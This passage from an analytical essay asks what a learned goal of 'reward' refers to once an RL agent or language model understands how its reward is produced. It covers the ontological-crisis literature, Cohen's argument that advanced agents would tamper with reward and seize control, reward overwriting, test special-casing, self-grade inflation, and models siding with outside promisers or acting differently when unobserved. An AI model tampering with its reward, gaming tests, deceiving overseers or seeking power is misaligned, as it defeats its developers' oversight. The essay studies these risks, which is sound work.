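| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc allows that it might conceivably stop one step short, because the corridor is longer than it thought. The right end is easy to translate because the agent can detect when it is there. The middle places look alike, so a goal about one of them becomes imprecise when translated.

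De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical when there are many. It also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions, and that both models use time steps of the same length. Finally, φ always produces an answer, so if the old goal concerned something that never existed, the method would still assign its utility to whatever in the new model behaved most like it.

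### A goal defined by the agent's inputs

De Blanc mentions that the problem can be avoided by defining the goal entirely in terms of what the agent receives through its sensors. The agent may change its mind about what causes its inputs, but the set of possible inputs stays the same. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) presents AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible by a formal measure, although no computer could run it exactly.

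In each cycle k, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, r_k. According to *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), it tries to maximise

r_k + r_{k+1} + ... + r_m

where m is the last cycle. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its inputs so far. A program that is n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), which favours simple explanations. A 10-bit program therefore has eight times the weight of a 13-bit program. If the next input contradicts the shorter program, AIXI discards it and relies more on the longer one.

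The two programs might describe different worlds, one made of atoms and the other of quantum fields. But both have to predict the number that arrives in the reward channel, and AIXI's goal refers only to that number. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI does not know its true reward function either. AIXI has to learn the reward function as part of the environment, and doing so doesn't change what it is trying to maximise.

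De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because people build agents to change things in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes. He would rather put what the designers care about directly into the utility function than leave it in an external system that the agent may try to manipulate.

Work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau supports his concern. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes their "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the agent averages 0.8 without the box. If it is 90 per cent sure that the box works, its expected reward from using the box is at least 0.9. Its expected reward without the box is at most 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 0.82, even if it would get the maximum in the other 10 per cent of cases. Exploring can make the agent surer that the box works, so an agent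 that maximises reward should end up using it. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs. In *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents like AIXI, an agent in a simple grid world modifies itself so that everything it perceives gives the maximum reward, and then stops trying to do anything useful.

Hibbard's solution is to have the agent learn a model of the world and calculate utility from it. He compares this with his concern for his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, but he cares about their actual state. Such an agent has a reason to avoid delusion, because a delusion would stop it from knowing how things really are. But its designers have to describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model. Hibbard says the agent would then fail or keep searching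 for a match. So his solution to delusion makes an ontological crisis possible again.

### Which number is the reward?

AIXI escapes the crisis because its definition specifies exactly which input is the reward. An agent that has only learned to care about "reward" has no such definition. When it finds out how its reward is produced, it may discover several things "reward" could have meant.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates three of them. A human or machine judge looks at the state of the world s, which has a true utility u\*(s), and sends out an inner reward ř. The agent observes

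r = d_s(ř)

where d_s represents anything that changes the number on its way to the agent. In chess, for example, the judge might send 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Normally d_s leaves the number alone, so winning the game, the judge's 1 and the agent's 1 all go together. If the agent alters its sensor to report 1 every time, it can lose the game, and the judge can send −1, but the agent will still observe 1.

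In AIXI's equation, the reward is a symbol the agent receives, but a real machine may store several copies of that number, as in the earlier coding episode.

### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would tend to settle on a number close to itself as its goal. Their idealised agent learns about its goal from observations, but it can never fully separate the reward message from what the message is about. When people send it a large reward because something pleases them, it may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

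Michael Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the computer gives that number to the agent as reward. The box is always right, so the designers have made no mistake about what to measure.

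The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. On the distal hypothesis, its reward is the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, it is the number the camera sees. Both fit everything that has happened so far. To test them, the agent could put paper showing a different number in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.4, the paper shows 0.9 and the agent gets 0.9, the distal hypothesis is false. Further tests might show that the reward is the number in a wire behind the camera, but no test could show that the reward differs from what the agent receives.

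Cohen lists six assumptions. The first four imply that an advanced agent would run such a test and then try to control what the camera sees. The last two concern whether it would succeed. The table also gives a situation in which each assumption might fail.

| Assumption | When it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would | The task is narrow enough to do well without working out the goal |
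| It plans rationally under uncertainty and sees the value of information | Designers deliberately build it to plan differently |
| It does not find the distal hypothesis vastly more plausible from the start | The task has little to do with the physical world, as in chess |
| Experiments are cheap | It cares only about the next few rewards |
| Some course of action available to it would give it lasting control of its reward | It can affect nothing outside a sealed room |
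| It can beat less capable opponents when winning is possible | Its opponents are as capable as it is |

An example with invented numbers shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent loses one unit of reward by running a test, and controlling the camera would bring an extra 0.4 units per step if the proximal hypothesis is true. If the agent gives this hypothesis a 1 per cent chance and expects 10,000 more steps, its expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000, or 40 units, so the test is worth running. With only five steps left, the expected gain is 0.02 units, so the agent should not run the test.

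A chess program might give the proximal hypothesis a chance of one in a billion, because "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler explanation than "I am in a computer on planet Earth, and I get reward when it records a win." The expected gain over 10,000 steps would then be only 0.000004 units. Cohen thinks an agent working in the real world is different because it has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

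One of the podcast's hosts suggested that the designers could hold paper in front of the camera during training and press a button marking the reward as invalid, to teach the agent that paper doesn't count. Cohen replied that a slightly amended proximal hypothesis could still fit this training: the reward is whatever the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the button. He thought that enough complications of this kind might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to give it much weight, and said he would like people to study the idea.

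Cohen's most alarming conclusion is that the agent would try to take over the world, because if it only covered the camera, people would notice and switch it off. Its goal has no stopping point, so even after it was safe from people, it could still raise its chance of getting the maximum reward for the next million years by protecting the camera from threats such as comets. This part of the argument depends on the agent caring about the distant future. An agent that cares only about the next hour has much less reason to seize power, although Cohen notes that it might try to break the clock that marks the end of the hour.

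### Does the agent have to want reward?

The podcast's hosts also raised Turner's objection that training by reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that wants reward. One of them compared RL to breeding dogs. If a breeder always picks the dog that is best at a task from a litter of ten, later dogs will be good at that task, but they don't need to know that anyone is selecting them.

Cohen answered with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it has to work out what counts as success in each game, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. Cohen says that he uses "reward" to mean only an observation treated this way. The agent can interfere with any such observation. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to.

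This answer shows that a capable agent needs evidence about success but need not value the evidence itself. A tennis player uses the scoreboard to find out who is winning, without wanting to alter it. Similarly, an agent could use the score to learn how to win and still want to win the game. It could form and even confirm the proximal hypothesis without wanting to act on it.

Cohen would describe such an agent as strongly biased towards the distal hypothesis, and he expects this kind of bias to limit what an agent can do. He discusses an agent trained on a game in which a star always appears on the right. If it becomes certain that its goal is to go right, it will fail when the star appears on the left, whereas a more open-minded agent would try one possibility and learn from the reward. But Cohen's own argument suggests that the open-minded agent might eventually stop playing and take control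 of the score. It would then get more reward but win fewer games, so whether it is more capable depends on which of the two we use to measure success.

Cohen also rejects Turner's comparison with evolution, because he thinks RL will be more thorough. Evolution can only select on what actually happens, and sperm banks have not existed long enough to have much effect on what people want. An RL system with a good model of the world could train on imagined situations and correct a motive before it failed in a real one.

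Turner's objection is also stronger for some algorithms than for others. AIXI predicts the reward from each plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction, so it pursues reward by definition, whereas the update rule for language models doesn't specify what goal the model ends up with. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, an online question about Turner's essay, reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. The questioner asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones.

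Designers may be able to remove some of an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) describes a principle called current-RF optimisation, under which an agent judges future outcomes by the reward function it has now. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting the function, because it would still judge the result by the current one. However, this protects only the function. If the function takes its information from a camera, the agent might still hold a piece of paper in front of the camera to feed it false information.

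### Learning late how reward works

Cohen's experiment shows the agent which number determines its reward. If the agent's goal is vague, it also has to decide which of the possible rewards it wanted, and the experiment can't settle that.

Suppose a supervisor trains a warehouse robot by pressing a button whenever the shelves look tidy. Each press sends a 1 to the robot's computer, where the robot can read it. At first the robot divides its experience into rewarded and unrewarded moments, and learns to pursue the rewarded ones. Later it learns about the supervisor, the button and the memory cell that holds the number. What it treated as reward could be the tidy shelves, the supervisor's signal or the number in memory. Until now the three have always occurred together, so nothing in its experience shows which one it was pursuing.

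If the robot decides that it wanted tidy shelves, it will keep working. If it decides that it wanted the supervisor's signal, it may try to deceive or coerce the supervisor. If it decides that it wanted the number, it may tamper with its own memory.

De Blanc's method would probably translate "reward" as the number. In the old model, a rewarded moment was one in which the robot read a 1, so a new state with the same reading would tend to count as "rewarded" even if the shelves were a mess. The method preserves what the agent can observe, which gave a sensible answer in the corridor but here gives the one the designers least want.

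People often handle similar discoveries without trouble. An employee who learns that wages are entries in a bank's database doesn't start to want database entries, because they know what they wanted the money for. A robot that wanted rewarded moments for their own sake would have no further purpose to guide it after such a discovery. If it had also come to care about tidy shelves, as it might if Turner is right, that goal could guide it.

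The worry is therefore that an agent could behave well for a long time, learn an ordinary fact about its training, and reinterpret its goal in a way nobody predicted. Its designers might see no warning, because all the interpretations had led to the same behaviour until then. This worry assumes that the agent forms its goal before it learns how reward works, but a language model usually reads about reward first.

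## Does having several meanings of reward remove the crisis or move it?

An agent can only have an ontological crisis if it starts with a crude picture of the world that it later outgrows, and a language model may never have had such a picture. Before its first RL episode, it has read about graders, scores, the averages subtracted from them, and parameter updates, and about computers that keep several copies of the same number. If it later learns that one of its answers scored 1 and that the algorithm turned this into 2/3, it learns two facts about its own history but doesn't have to give up any idea it was using.

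### The case for removal

If the warehouse robot had read its manual before starting work, it could have formed a goal specifically about the supervisor's signal. Learning which wall the button was on would not have made that goal less clear. De Blanc's translation between the old and new models would have been easy, because everything in the new model would already have had a counterpart in the old one.

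The order of training helps too, since RL mostly strengthens ideas that a model already uses. A model that thinks "the grader will probably check leap years" already has an idea of a grader. If it later learns that the grader was a set of ten tests plus a reward model, that adds detail to the idea without overturning it.

The model can even be wrong about much of its training and still refer to the right thing. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, argues that a term can keep its referent through large changes in theory when there are no other suitable referents nearby. Suppose a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5. We can conclude that there are ten coins despite the small error, because the number of coins must be whole. In the same way, if a model believes that PPO trained it when the developers used a method that compares groups of attempts, its idea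 of the grader's score still refers to the grader's score.

Pretraining text omits training methods that companies keep secret or that were published after developers collected the text. If a new method replaced scores with written comments, the goal of a model that sought high scores might become unclear. Even then, the model would start with detailed knowledge of feedback, because its pretraining text describes many forms of it.

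I think this removes most, if not all, of the crisis as de Blanc described it. A well-read model is unlikely to discover that the world contains nothing like the reward it was seeking. But the argument assumes that the model's goal was about one thing, and reading can't guarantee that. A robot that had read its manual would know about tidy shelves, the supervisor's signal and the number in memory. But if the three always occurred together, it could still have learned to pursue good moments without its goal being about any one of them.

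### What did Newton mean by "mass"?

Physics has a well-known case of a word that turned out to fit two things. Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same for every observer. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that no quantity meets both conditions. Proper mass, m, is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity does not give the momentum. Relativistic mass does give the momentum, but it depends on how fast the body is moving relative to the observer:

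M = m / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At the speed of a rifle bullet, the two masses differ by about six parts in a trillion, which Newton could not have measured.

In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that there is no fact of the matter about which of the two quantities Newton meant by "mass". Field held that the word partially denoted both, as Yang (2021) explains in *Do Kuhn's Cases of the Theory-Change from Newtonian to Einsteinian Physics...*. When Newton said that a cannonball has more mass than a musket ball, his statement was true because it holds on either reading. When the readings disagree, nothing settles whether a statement was true.

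Field's later paper *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives an example from before Newton, when people did not distinguish mass from weight. On the Earth's surface, an object with more mass almost always weighs more too. But a 10-kilogram anvil on the Moon has more mass than a 5-kilogram anvil on Earth and weighs less, because the Moon's gravity is about a sixth of the Earth's. Field's view implies that there is no right answer to whether the anvil on the Moon is "heavier" in the old sense of the word.

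As a word, "reward" is mostly like "bank", an ordinary ambiguous word, rather than like "mass". Someone who arranges to meet a friend at the bank has separate ideas of a riverside and a building, means one of them, and can say which. A language model seems to handle "reward" in much the same way when it discusses credit card rewards in one answer and reward functions in the next.

A goal that RL has strengthened may be more like Newton's "mass". Suppose a model's reasoning often includes "this should do well" before it chooses an answer. That phrase could refer to the grader's verdict, the number that the algorithm receives or the effect on the model's parameters, and in training these nearly always rose together. Unlike Newton, the model has learned the difference between these meanings, but that knowledge may not have played a part in the reasoning that training strengthened. Similarly,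 a physicist who knows the difference between mass and weight can complain that a suitcase is heavy without meaning one rather than the other.

A trained network's parameters already determine what it would do if the candidate aims called for different actions. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that had learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward. Moving the coin is enough to tell which of the two an agent like this pursues. A language model is harder to test this way, because its choice may depend on how the question comes up. If it sides with the user when writing a letter and with the grader when writing code, neither behaviour shows which aim was the real one.

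Field distinguishes facts that nobody can find out, such as some details of the inside of a black hole, from questions that have no factual answer. Better tools for inspecting a model could uncover a goal that it has but doesn't report, but if training never settled which reading of "reward" applies, there is no answer for them to uncover. Asking the model would not help either, since "I want reward" could be a sincere answer on every reading.

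### Can a definition be repaired?

In *Theory-Dependent Terms*, David Papineau (1996) agrees that scientific definitions are loose but argues that this is usually harmless. For example, nobody has decided whether having a nucleus is part of the definition of "atom", but the same things count as atoms in our world either way. Looseness causes trouble only when different versions of a definition pick out different things, or when one version picks out nothing.

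Papineau accepts that "mass" was one of the troublesome cases. The remedy is to tighten the definition, but he doubts that any one way of tightening it is objectively right. For example, physicists once thought heat and electricity were both fluids. After learning otherwise, they kept the word "electricity" but dropped "caloric", their name for the heat fluid, although the two discoveries were alike. He suspects the choice had more to do with whether the scientists wanted to seem traditional or radical than with what they had discovered.

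This is a good reply to Field for a scientific word, because the indeterminacy lasts only until people notice it and choose a new definition, and their choice doesn't affect how the planets move. But when the word describes an agent's goal, the choice of definition changes what the agent does. If nothing makes it right to narrow "reward" to the user's approval rather than to the stored number, then something other than the word's meaning will determine which one the agent pursues, perhaps a stray sentence in the prompt.

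Yang doubts the example itself, because relativistic mass fits badly into the mathematics of relativity and Einstein advised against using it in 1948. Yang still accepts that Newton's word was indeterminate, but argues that both kinds of mass belong to a single object, the energy-momentum four-vector, which combines a body's energy with its momentum in three directions. Neither argument applies to the senses of reward, because the user's approval and the stored number both exist and are not two aspects of one quantity. They are connected only because training usually makes one follow the other.

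Norton's distinction between dense and sparse sets of referents gives a more mixed result. A person's approval and a number in memory are so different that a model could be very wrong about both without confusing them. But the reward signal, its copy in the log and the advantage are much alike, so a small change in what the model believes about the software could change which one it aims for. This would usually make no difference until the model could write to one of them.

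### Three ways of acting on an unsettled goal

A model could act without deciding what reward means by giving some weight to each reading and choosing the option with the highest weighted total. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.5 to the user's approval, 0.4 to the grader's score and 0.1 to the stored number. It can do honest work, special-case the tests or overwrite the stored number with 10.

| Option | Approval (0.5) | Grader's score (0.4) | Stored number (0.1) | Total | Total if the stored number is divided by 10 |
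|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.869 |
| Special-casing the tests | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Overwriting the number | 0 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.08 | 0.18 |

Overwriting has the highest total, although it comes last on the two readings that together have 90 per cent of the weight, because approval and the grader's score have a maximum of 1, whereas the memory cell can hold a 10. If the model divides the stored number by 10 before adding, honest work has the highest total by a wide margin. The weights are the same in both columns of totals, so the decision depends only on how many units of stored number are worth one unit of approval.

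The meaning of "reward" doesn't set that exchange rate. With these figures, overwriting beats honest work whenever one unit of stored number counts for more than about 0.86 units of approval. Dividing by 10 doesn't always prevent this. If the cell could hold 1,000, overwriting would still win, with a total of 10.08. A cap would work better. If the model treated every stored number above 1 as 1, overwriting would score 0.18 however large the number was. But the model would need a reason to adopt a cap, and someone who cared about the stored number would see no reason to ignore most of it.

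Developers can create a mild version of the overwriting option without any hacking. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) analyses a set-up in which a model answers a question, grades its own answer between 0 and 1, and receives that grade as its reward. If the answer is worth 0.7, an honest grade earns 0.7 and a grade of 1 earns 1. A grade of 1 therefore earns more than an honest grade unless the answer is perfect, and models in the experiments did inflate their grades. Having read what "reward" is supposed to measure does not change this incentive.

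A model could instead interpret "reward" according to context. It might take the word to mean approval when writing a letter, the grader's score when it sees a list of tests, and the stored number when repairing training software. This would avoid the problem of units, because the model would never add unlike quantities together. But in the example, it would do honest work in the first setting, special-case the tests in the second, and overwrite the stored number in the third. Developers would learn very little about what it would do with the software by testing it on letters. Anyone who could change the apparent context, perhaps by adding a list of tests to a letter, could also change the model's aim.

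The choice might not follow the context reliably. If the model adopted one reading at random for each task, with probabilities equal to the weights above, it would overwrite the number in one task out of ten. Over 20 tasks, the chance of it doing so at least once would be about 88 per cent. A small weight on a bad reading is therefore dangerous here in a different way, because the model would eventually act on that reading even though the others outweigh it.

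Further training might also let one reading take over. Suppose the model can't overwrite anything during training, and each reading guides a share of attempts equal to its weight. When approval guides an attempt, the model does the work honestly and scores 0.9. When either of the other readings does, the model special-cases the tests and scores 1.0, so the average is 0.95. Under the equation that Barzdukas and colleagues use, the weight on approval initially falls at a rate of 0.025, while the weight on the grader's score rises at 0.020 and the weight on the stored number at 0.005. The model would probably come to pursue the grader's score almost everywhere.

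That outcome is at least easy to predict, and developers could test for it. It also depends on the grader, which they can improve. If the grader gave honest work the highest score, the same action would be best under all three readings in training, with no loss of approval. Takeover seems the best of these arrangements only if the grader is good. Weighting seems the worst when one reading has no upper limit, because that reading can determine the choice even if it is the least plausible.

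### Does the textbook account apply to me?

A model that has learned the different meanings of "reward" must still work out how they apply to its own case. It may have learned that developers score code with tests, reward models or both, but not which of these scored its own code. Its pretraining corpus can describe earlier models, but not the model's own RL, which happens after pretraining.

Two models with the same textbook knowledge could therefore associate "my grader" with different things, one with a program that runs tests and the other with a person who reads the code. They would write the same function whenever it would both pass the tests and satisfy the person. The difference might appear when the model can add a reassuring comment, which could please a person but would not affect the test results.

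Other people can also exploit a mistaken connection. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what happens when RL rewards misbehaviour, includes a set of test messages from someone who claims to be involved in the model's training. In the basic version, John says he is one of the graders, warns that he gives low scores for hedging, and asks the model to keep the conversation from OpenAI. Other versions change John's name to Maria or make the same request without the word "grader". In another, John adds that he is off duty and that nobody is scoring the conversation.

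These variations help distinguish between a model's possible aims, because different aims should produce different responses. A model that gives in to John but not to the paraphrase has probably learned to react to particular words. A model that aims for a high score has no reason to please John once he says he is off duty, provided it believes him. A model that aims for a grader's good opinion may still try to please him, since he can still form an opinion of it. A model with an accurate picture of its own training might doubt every version, because the graders in most RL do not identify themselves in the prompt.

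Reading about RL reduces this difficulty. A model that knows the score comes after the answer has some protection against people who claim to be giving scores in the conversation. But general knowledge about RL isn't enough for the model to decide whether the current prompt is part of its training.

### Whose reward?

A model that knows exactly how its developers trained it could still be unsure how far "my reward" extends. The existing evidence doesn't settle whether a model would care only about reward in the current episode or also about the reward its other copies receive. The answer may depend partly on which sense of reward the model has in mind. If it takes reward to be this user's approval of this reply, it would have little reason to consider other copies, but if it takes reward to be the numbers that a training job produces, it could easily care about all of those numbers, including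 the ones its copies receive.

Field discusses linked choices of this kind, using the example of a community that writes / and \ for the two square roots of −1. Nothing determines which symbol corresponds to our i, but once we match one to i, the other must be −i. Settling what "reward" means for a model would constrain the meaning of "my" less strictly, but it would make some readings of "my" much more natural than others.

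People outside the developer's organisation could also try to supply the reward. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Mallen argues that someone who hoped to gain control of a model could promise to reward it later for its help. The promise might be credible, because rewarding a past action takes very little effort for someone who controls the training. Mallen thinks it is possible, though quite uncertain, that this could work even if no one communicates a promise to the model. The model might guess who will eventually be in charge and act now to please them.

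How exposed a model is to such offers depends on what it takes reward to mean. A model that wants whatever will finally reinforce its present action has a reason to consider who will control the computers next year. A stranger's promise is irrelevant to a model that wants a good verdict from the grader its developers chose. So even if the difference between these two meanings had no effect during training, it could determine which side the model takes in a struggle for control.

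Mallen suggests that developers try to settle the matter in advance by training several copies of a model in situations that look identical, using reward functions written by different people, and deploying only the copy that learned from the developers' own rewards. That copy would then have a history of acting on the developers' rewards in situations where someone else's might equally well have applied. The proposal, which is still untested, is meant to teach the model whose rewards count instead of leaving it to work that out.

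### What happens when nobody is grading?

A deployed model often has no grader. Mallen considers a model that has sought high reward throughout training and then receives striking evidence that no reward is available. For example, it might have evidence that its own work has transformed the world around it, and information that its developers do not train models during deployment. The model can easily interpret this evidence, but it has no instruction for what to do when the reward it sought is unavailable.

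One possibility is that the model carries on as if it were in training, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls conditioning on being in training. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a task is part of training. Its desire for reward has a strength of 1, and its desire to spare the user some inconvenience 0.2. A conditioning model ignores the 99 per cent chance that nobody is grading, so it compares 1 with 0.2 and pursues reward. A model that scales its desire for reward by that 1 per cent chance compares 0.01 with 0.2 and helps the user.

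Training may favour the conditioning model, because the other kind will sometimes slack off when it wrongly believes training is over. Mallen adds that this pressure could be weak, because during training a model may never be as sure that it has been deployed as it later becomes in deployment. Training would then never penalise what the model does when it is that sure.

A model that stops acting for reward falls back on its other motives, which could be good or bad. Mallen expects that a reward-seeker with a little virtue might do better safety research once it believes nobody is scoring it, but one with a slight interest in power might become more dangerous. The model could also start to reflect on what it wants, which Mallen regards as highly unpredictable. A desire for reward right now gives a model little reason to pass that desire on, whereas almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve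 with more copies of the model working on it. A copy that adopted such a goal might spread it to others through shared memory files.

Some choices are so broad in scope that the idea of reward barely applies to them. Mallen calls this poor universalisability and asks how a model would regard having full control of its own reward process, or of the stars. A reward model would still score a plan for settling another galaxy, even though nobody has ever compared two such plans for it to learn from. Like de Blanc's translation method, it would always produce an answer, so getting one is no reason to trust it.

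Full control of the reward process causes a further problem. A verdict is worth seeking only if the one being judged can't dictate it. A model that can give itself the maximum score whatever it does can't use the aim of scoring well to decide what to do, even though that idea of reward worked in training.

Meinke offers a more hopeful possibility. In the comment where he declined to specify how a model thinks of reward, he added that a reward-seeker might behave well in a new situation if it asked what a good reward model would reward there. The question makes sense even when no reward model exists. Suppose a model is looking after a company's computers over a holiday and finds a fault in a safety monitor, and nobody will ever check whether it reported the fault. A model that wants a favourable verdict from whoever is checking has no reason to report it, but one that asks what a good grader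 would say probably will, because people have written a great deal about what conscientious employees do.

Wide reading helps here, because an agent that knew only a button and a light would have no idea what a good grader was. But what the model does now depends mostly on what it takes "good" to mean, and that word has several meanings too. A good grader might be one that predicts what the developers would choose, or one that recognises what is actually right. Both would probably want the model to report the broken monitor, but they might disagree about what it should do with the stars. A model that had learned from careless graders could also conclude that a good grader accepts special-cased tests.

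Still, "what would a good judge decide?" seems a better question for a model to face than "which number did I want?" People already argue about the first question and can give reasons for their answers, but it is hard to see what would count as a reason for preferring one copy of a number in memory to another.

### If reward was never the goal

On Turner's view, most of these difficulties may never arise. RL could produce a model that cares about solving the user's problem and writing working code, and that has some habits that happen to score well. Such a model could learn all about graders and stored numbers without reinterpreting anything, just as an employee who enjoys the work can read about the company's bonus scheme without wondering what the job was for.

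The kludges that Mallen describes fit this picture, since they involve no general wish for reward. Each narrower motive in such a mixture could have unclear cases of its own. For example, "make the tests pass" gives no guidance when there are no tests. But that motive would probably be inactive then while others guided the model, so there would be many small gaps instead of one large one.

The crisis also doesn't arise for a model that special-cases tests only because it falsely believes that people want it to. Its goal of doing what people want stays clear as it learns more, and giving up the false belief only corrects an ordinary mistake.

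How far this answer applies is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is uneven. The late o3 checkpoint's response to its grader's preferences in code is hard to explain if beliefs about graders played no part in its motives, but other models may differ. A wish for reward can also be one motive among several, and its strength can vary. The less a model's behaviour depends on reward, the less it matters that the model can't say which reward it meant.

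### If reward is only evidence

De Font-Reaulx's account suggests that a model could care about its rewards without facing a crisis, because it would treat them as evidence about something else. Similarly, a scientist who learns how a thermometer works gets better at reading it and doesn't begin to doubt that she was measuring temperature.

Suppose the model cares about whether it has solved the user's problem, and starts with a probability of 0.5 that it has. Correct solutions get a score of at least 0.9 in 80 per cent of cases, and wrong ones in 20 per cent. By Bayes' rule, seeing such a score raises the probability to 0.8. If the model overwrites the stored score with 10, it will see a 10 whether or not it has solved the problem, so the probability stays at 0.5. This is why, on de Font-Reaulx's account, a rational agent has no reason to forge its own reward.

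The problem of exchange rates also disappears. In the weighting example, the model would treat the grader's score and the stored number as more or less reliable signs of whether the work was good, rather than as goods to add to the user's approval. It would give no weight to a sign it had forged. When it discovered that the tests missed leap years, it would trust a pass a little less.

This is an attractive description of how a model ought to treat its scores, but it has two requirements that training may not meet. First, the model must care about something other than reward, which may raise the same questions. If it cares about the user's good, for instance, it still has to decide whether that means what users approve of or what benefits them. Second, the signals must be right on average, and graders' scores often aren't. If a reward model overrates flattery and the language model doesn't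 know this, the language model will treat the high scores as evidence that flattery is valuable.

Ordinary RL also applies the same update however the model interprets its scores. A person can discount a compliment after learning it was insincere, but RL makes a flattering answer that scored well more likely even if the model would have dismissed the score as a mistake. A model could therefore sincerely describe reward as only evidence while training gradually made it more inclined to seek high scores.
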